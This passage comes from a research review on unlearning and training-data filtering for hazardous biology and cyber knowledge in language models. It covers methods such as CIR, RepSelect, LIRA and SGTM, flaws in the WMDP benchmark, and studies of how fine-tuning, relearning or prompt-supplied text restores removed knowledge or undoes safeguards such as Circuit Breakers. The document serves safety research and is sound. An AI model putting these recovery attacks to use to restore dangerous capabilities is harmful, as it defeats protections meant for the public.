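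| MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 60.3% |
| CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 64.8% |
| CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.5% |

MCU did little on its own, which is surprising if the dominant components are the main problem. A likely reason is that MCU removes these components only from the gradient at the layer's output and leaves the activations that enter the matrix unfiltered, so the weight change can still respond to many unrelated inputs. Filtering only the gradients also worked poorly in RepSelect's tests.

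However, MCU helped when added to CIR, and a control supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was 29.7% on biology and 37.6% on cyber, almost exactly the same as with CIR alone. The benefit therefore seems to depend on which directions are removed, not just how many.

The differences are small for such short tests, though. On about 29 biology questions, the improvement from 29.7% to 26.4% amounts to roughly one question. The results also varied erratically with the number of dominant directions removed. Removing two raised biology accuracy after relearning to 36.7%, while removing four lowered it to 24.3%.

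Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does not target minor components, but combined with CIR it did about as well as MCU. SAM unlearns in a way that should still work if the weights later change slightly. After relearning, the combination left cyber accuracy at 28.5%, better than MCU's 31.6%, but it did worse than MCU on biology, where its accuracy was 31.4%. Avoiding dominant components is therefore probably not the only way to make unlearning last.

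### Durable, but not necessarily erased

These methods may resist disjoint relearning without erasing anything, like Deeb and Roger's example of a method that hides each fact in a different place. If minor components are specific to individual facts, unlearning may add a separate correction for each fact, triggered only by that fact's activation. Training on other facts would then not teach the model to undo the correction for a fact about France, even if the original association were still in the weights.

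Attacks designed for these methods also failed, but their failure doesn't rule this out. Sondej and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of how RepSelect works and restricted relearning to the weak directions. The probability of the correct answers rose only from 2.0% to 2.7%. But the attacker had to calculate those directions from other facts, so they might not have matched the ones that mattered.

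Xiao and colleagues also gave their attacker the original model. The attack trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on some of the removed facts. When the model had been unlearned with CIR and MCU, this raised accuracy on the other cyber facts only from 25.8% to 28.7%. The same attack restored accuracy completely after unlearning with gradient ascent. Nobody with the original model would need this attack. It is still a demanding test, although the attack did not train on the facts used to measure accuracy.

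These results are valuable for security because a real attacker may not know the missing facts either, but they don't yet show that CIR, RepSelect or MCU erases knowledge.

### Models with less entanglement

All of these studies change the unlearning method and infer that shared representations cause the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small models (254 million parameters each) on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to forget and most other subjects as the knowledge to keep.

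To separate the two, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. During the special phase of training, biology articles could change only these parts. The researchers switched them off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. The six models spent 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training in this phase. By three measures, more time in this phase made the model's representations of biology and other subjects more distinct, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

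The researchers then unlearned biology with three methods and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With a form of gradient ascent, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models did. The ratio was about the same with RMU, which did very little damage in any model. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the ordinary model lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

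Closely related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, are a harder test. The advantage was again about fourfold with gradient ascent, but there was no clear pattern with RMU.

This is the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, since neither the data nor the method can explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may also have changed other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is where the models store biology knowledge, because the training that separates it from other subjects also concentrates it in a few neurons. The study supports the claim that shared representations make unlearning more damaging, but it didn't test relearning, so it doesn't show whether they also make unlearning easier to reverse.

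### Damage to subjects nobody asked to remove

CIR and RepSelect protect other knowledge by avoiding directions that many texts share, but they might miss overlap between two subjects in a direction that few others use. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, measured the damage such overlap can cause. They used gradient ascent and NPO to remove groups of entities, such as people and products, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then asked the models about other entities with overlapping representations, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

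The overlapping entities lost 0.331 points on average, although they were not targets for removal. They lost only 0.052 when the researchers removed random groups of the same size. Entities chosen as unrelated controls lost 0.082 in the first case and 0.027 in the second, so a test of general knowledge could easily miss most of the damage.

Some of the affected entities were medical terms. After gradient ascent, Llama's score on them fell from 0.83 to 0.51, about as low as its score on the entities it was supposed to forget (0.52). This drop was hard to predict from their names, because their spelling overlap with the removed entities averaged just 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similarity in meaning was moderate.

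Avoiding common directions may not be enough to prevent collateral damage. Li and colleagues rescaled the representations before comparing them, so that the directions with the most variation would not dominate the result. The overlap that predicted damage was therefore more than the general similarity that CIR removes, and filtering out the common directions could leave that overlap in place. Nobody has tested this, and the study used neither CIR nor RepSelect.

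The evidence that this overlap causes the damage is also incomplete. The random groups matched the others in size, but not in how thoroughly the model forgot them, and weaker forgetting would also cause less damage elsewhere. For a sample of pairs, the overlap was almost perfect when the model read only the names. When the names appeared in questions, it averaged only 0.26, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

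Li and colleagues only partly repaired the damage afterwards. They retrained the models on the affected entities while still trying to suppress the ones the models were supposed to forget. In one test with NPO on Llama, the score on the affected entities rose from 0.49 to 0.74, but the score on the entities to be forgotten also rose, from 0.29 to 0.59.

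## Applying the evidence to biological and cyber knowledge

Most of the edits that researchers have examined in detail removed facts about athletes, novelists or invented people. Such facts suit the methods because each has a named subject and a short answer. A biological fact of the same form, such as the family a virus belongs to, probably passes through the same stages of lookup and extraction. But someone planning an attack would want a model to explain procedures, solve problems and correct mistakes, and experiments with facts about athletes don't show how to remove that kind of help. The evidence on hazardous knowledge comes almost entirely from WMDP, so its value depends on what a WMDP score means.

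### What a WMDP score measures

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge and not the ability to cause harm, which may also require using tools and reasoning about images. The questions also deliberately leave out the most dangerous information. The benchmark therefore favours broad edits over precise ones, because an edit that removed only the most dangerous facts would hardly change the score, while one that removed only the less dangerous facts around them would look like a success.

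A model can also answer many of the questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on biology. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, leaving a cleaner set of 868. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model is shown only the question, and they compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length.

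The table compares an ordinary model with two that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. It shows percent accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Even on the cleaner questions, the filtered models kept about half of the ordinary model's margin above chance. Some knowledge may have got past the filters, but they scored at about chance when they could not compare the options. Much of the remaining margin therefore probably comes from clues that the cleaning missed, so a multiple-choice score of 35% after an edit is weak evidence that the knowledge survived.

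Some of the questions are not hazardous at all. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, reviewed a sample of 128 cyber questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A perfect edit would leave that knowledge intact. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58% on the cyber questions. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless ones and guessed on the other 108, it would score

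$$\frac{0.25 \cdot 108 + 0.58 \cdot 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The harmless questions tend to be easier, and if the model answered all of them correctly, it would score 37%. Most studies treat 25% as the ideal score, but a model that scores that low has probably lost some harmless knowledge or become worse at choosing an option. The share of harmless questions was estimated from a small sample and could plausibly be between 10% and 23%.

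TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors that several unlearning studies use, has a similar problem. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B could answer about 63% of its multiple-choice questions before the model had learned anything about these authors. They removed the questions that revealed their own answers.

Sondej and Yang filtered WMDP more strictly and kept only 144 biology and 203 cyber questions, about a tenth of each set. This makes each question more informative but the score less precise. At 30% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.5 points on the full biology set, 7.5 points on the 144 questions, and 17 points on the roughly 29 left for testing after disjoint relearning.

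### Facts in biology, skills in cybersecurity

Much hazardous biology consists of specific experimental findings published in a limited number of papers. They appear alongside ordinary biology, which uses the same names for viruses, genes and laboratory methods. Cyber ability is less like a collection of facts. Attackers mostly use the same programming languages and debugging methods as developers, and finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as hacking and defence.

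Researchers have not yet run matched recognition-side and output-side edits on both biological and cyber knowledge, so the predictions below are inferences except where an experiment tests them.

In biology, a recognition-side edit should cover many wordings at once if the model represents hazardous subjects in a distinctive way, but it could also impair answers to doctors who ask about the same viruses. CRISP tests this risk by targeting the difference between hazardous and harmless biology. It brought Llama's score on hazardous biology close to chance with little damage to ordinary biology. This suggests that, at least for multiple-choice questions, hazardous and harmless biology are separable enough for this kind of edit to work.

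An output-side edit could in principle be more precise, removing one finding about a virus while keeping the model's other knowledge of the virus. This requires either a full list of the findings or features as specific as the findings. PISCES was not tested on WMDP, and its features for uranium were too coarse. Precise removal of hazardous biology from value weights is therefore still a prediction.

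Recognition-side edits face a different problem in cybersecurity. An attack often differs from a defence in its purpose, which a user can omit or lie about. An edit triggered by requests that look like attacks would miss the same task presented as routine testing.

Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, offers a partial test. It trains a classifier to distinguish hazardous security questions from ordinary ones using the model's internal representation of the question. It then changes the model's middle layers to make the two harder to tell apart, retrains the classifier and repeats. The part of the loss that suppresses knowledge depends only on the question, not the answer, so the edit targets recognition. In Gemma 2 9B, LIRA lowered the cyber score from 58% to 37%, the top of the range for a perfect edit, with almost no effect on general computing questions. RMU lowered the score three points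 further, but its output often included nonsense.

This result shows that a recognition-side edit can separate WMDP's cyber questions from computing in general. General computing questions don't test whether such an edit can separate attack from defence, which is harder. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and that the knowledge may still be in the model.

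Output-side edits look least promising for cyber ability. Value weights that support programming are useful for both attack and defense, so removing their content would damage both. Removing narrower content, such as the details of one known flaw, would leave the skill needed to find others. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests that editing more entangled knowledge does more damage to other abilities, but nobody has measured whether cyber knowledge is more entangled than biology in the same model. The relearning results for CIR fit the prediction, since training restored more of the lost accuracy on cyber than on biology, but those tests were very small.

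A model may also keep a skill that a multiple-choice test fails to detect. It could forget the names of techniques and score at chance on WMDP, but still find a flaw in a program by reading the code and trying things out.

### Working the answer out, or looking it up

If an edit removes "basketball" from everything the model retrieves for Michael Jordan but leaves "Chicago Bulls", the model may still recall the team and then the sport it plays, if it can reason in steps. The same could happen with hazardous knowledge. More capable models could reconstruct more of it, so removal might protect least in the models that cause the most concern. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can piece together knowledge from hints scattered through their training data, and they leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that would pass a filter.

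How serious this is depends on whether the knowledge can be recovered by reasoning. Reasoning cannot recover an isolated fact, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded. Many findings in experimental biology are similar, because someone had to do an experiment to learn them. A flaw in a program, however, can be found by reasoning about the code, and a model with the right tools can check its guesses. The argument is therefore probably much stronger for cyber knowledge than for biology, although careful experiments on either would help test this.

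A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, or let the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models that had never learned the material still did well when given the abstract.

Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to scramble its internal vectors on hazardous text, blocked correct answers even when the prompt supplied the relevant text. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still understand it in a prompt unless its processing of such text is disrupted. This is a reason to add a recognition-side edit even to a model that lacks the knowledge, at least against people who can only send prompts. The edit is not enough against someone with the weights, because none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined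 with supplied text.

The argument from search also has good replies. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information has less need of the model. Finding the right paper also takes knowledge. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search more effectively than novices and think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. A company with a closed model can even benefit from this weakness by removing the knowledge from the model and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

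These replies suggest that removal can still make an attack harder, especially when the missing knowledge is experimental and hard to find, but they don't show that removal is a complete safeguard.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* mainly studies an alternative to editing, which is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build their filters, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers related to hazardous biology, and kept the terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology. The strong filter removed documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same except in the final stage, where a small classifier checked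 the flagged documents and those classified as harmless were restored, reducing the share removed in that stage to about 5%.

Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. MMLU accuracy was 44.7% with the weak filter and 45.7% without it. The researchers also trained both models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, to check that the filtered model had not simply seen too few of them. Both models improved by about two points on the cleaner WMDP questions, and the gap between them remained.

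The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not restore any hazardous biology knowledge in the filtered models, which is strong evidence of a real difference between the two methods.

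The 10,000-step figure is less certain, because the filtered model that Rosati and colleagues attacked failed after far fewer steps. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

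They also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, which resembles an output-side edit that overwrites a fact. The false documents made relearning slightly slower at best and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about biology to exploit clues in the test.

Filtering has practical drawbacks that editing avoids. A developer has to decide what to remove before training, and each of these fairly small models took about 15,600 GPU hours to train. CIR needs less than three GPU-seconds for each fact it removes from an existing model. Filters also flag harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where more than half of what it flags is harmless.

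According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad field of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. This favours filtering for biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at viral proteins but no worse at other proteins, and the larger models declined most. For cybersecurity, a filter that covered the whole field would also remove much of the material on programming.

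### Parameters that a developer can delete

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains the model on the unwanted material but tries to confine what it learns to parts that the developer can delete. The training reserves a few attention heads and neurons for biology, as in the later experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, but SGTM then sets these to zero. This deletes the keys and values of the reserved neurons together, so the developer doesn't have to find out afterwards which weights hold which fact.

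SGTM's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialise, unlabelled articles on the same subject mostly update them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then deleting Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, all of which filtering would have left in the training data. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the number missed.

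For a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. Half of the fine-tuning text was biology.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
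|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models provide a baseline that most relearning tests lack. RMU's model took about a seventh as long to relearn the subject as the strictly filtered model did, so it must have kept most of what it needed. SGTM's model took as long as a model that had hardly seen the subject.

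Part of SGTM's resistance may come from slightly worse general performance, since the method wastes about 5% of the training compute. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early to match its general performance, its later progress was about the same as with the biology filter. The models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, and the researchers expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to knowledge supplied in the prompt. However, one training run produces two models, one with the knowledge and one without, which would suit the tiered access that Li and colleagues proposed.

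In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train on filtered data but regularly interrupt the training with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, here medicine. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model trained only on filtered data to match an unfiltered model. Because the resulting model was harder to teach than one that never saw the subject, the method creates resistance to learning more than it removes knowledge. This resistance could also make the model harder to adapt for legitimate medical work.

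### What developers of open models do

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section, though some of these passages concerned later training stages, not the original data. None of the documentation mentioned training the model to resist tampering, a category that includes durable unlearning. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of what malicious fine-tuning could achieve, and its filtering was ineffective in that test. Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they publish.

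GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was one of the four models with nothing on data selection. In November 2026, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call data filtering one of the most durable defences available. They are much more doubtful about unlearning, which they say hides hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and they cite methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They consider removable modules promising but so far proven only at small scale.

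Z.AI, for example, limited early access to GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its API, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Staged access gives defenders time to prepare, but it builds no protection into the weights themselves, so it offers none once they are public.

Other companies are still investigating. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines rejects indiscriminate release and says it is particularly interested in whether developers can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, has experimented with filtering training data. Its researchers used a classifier to score documents for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest.
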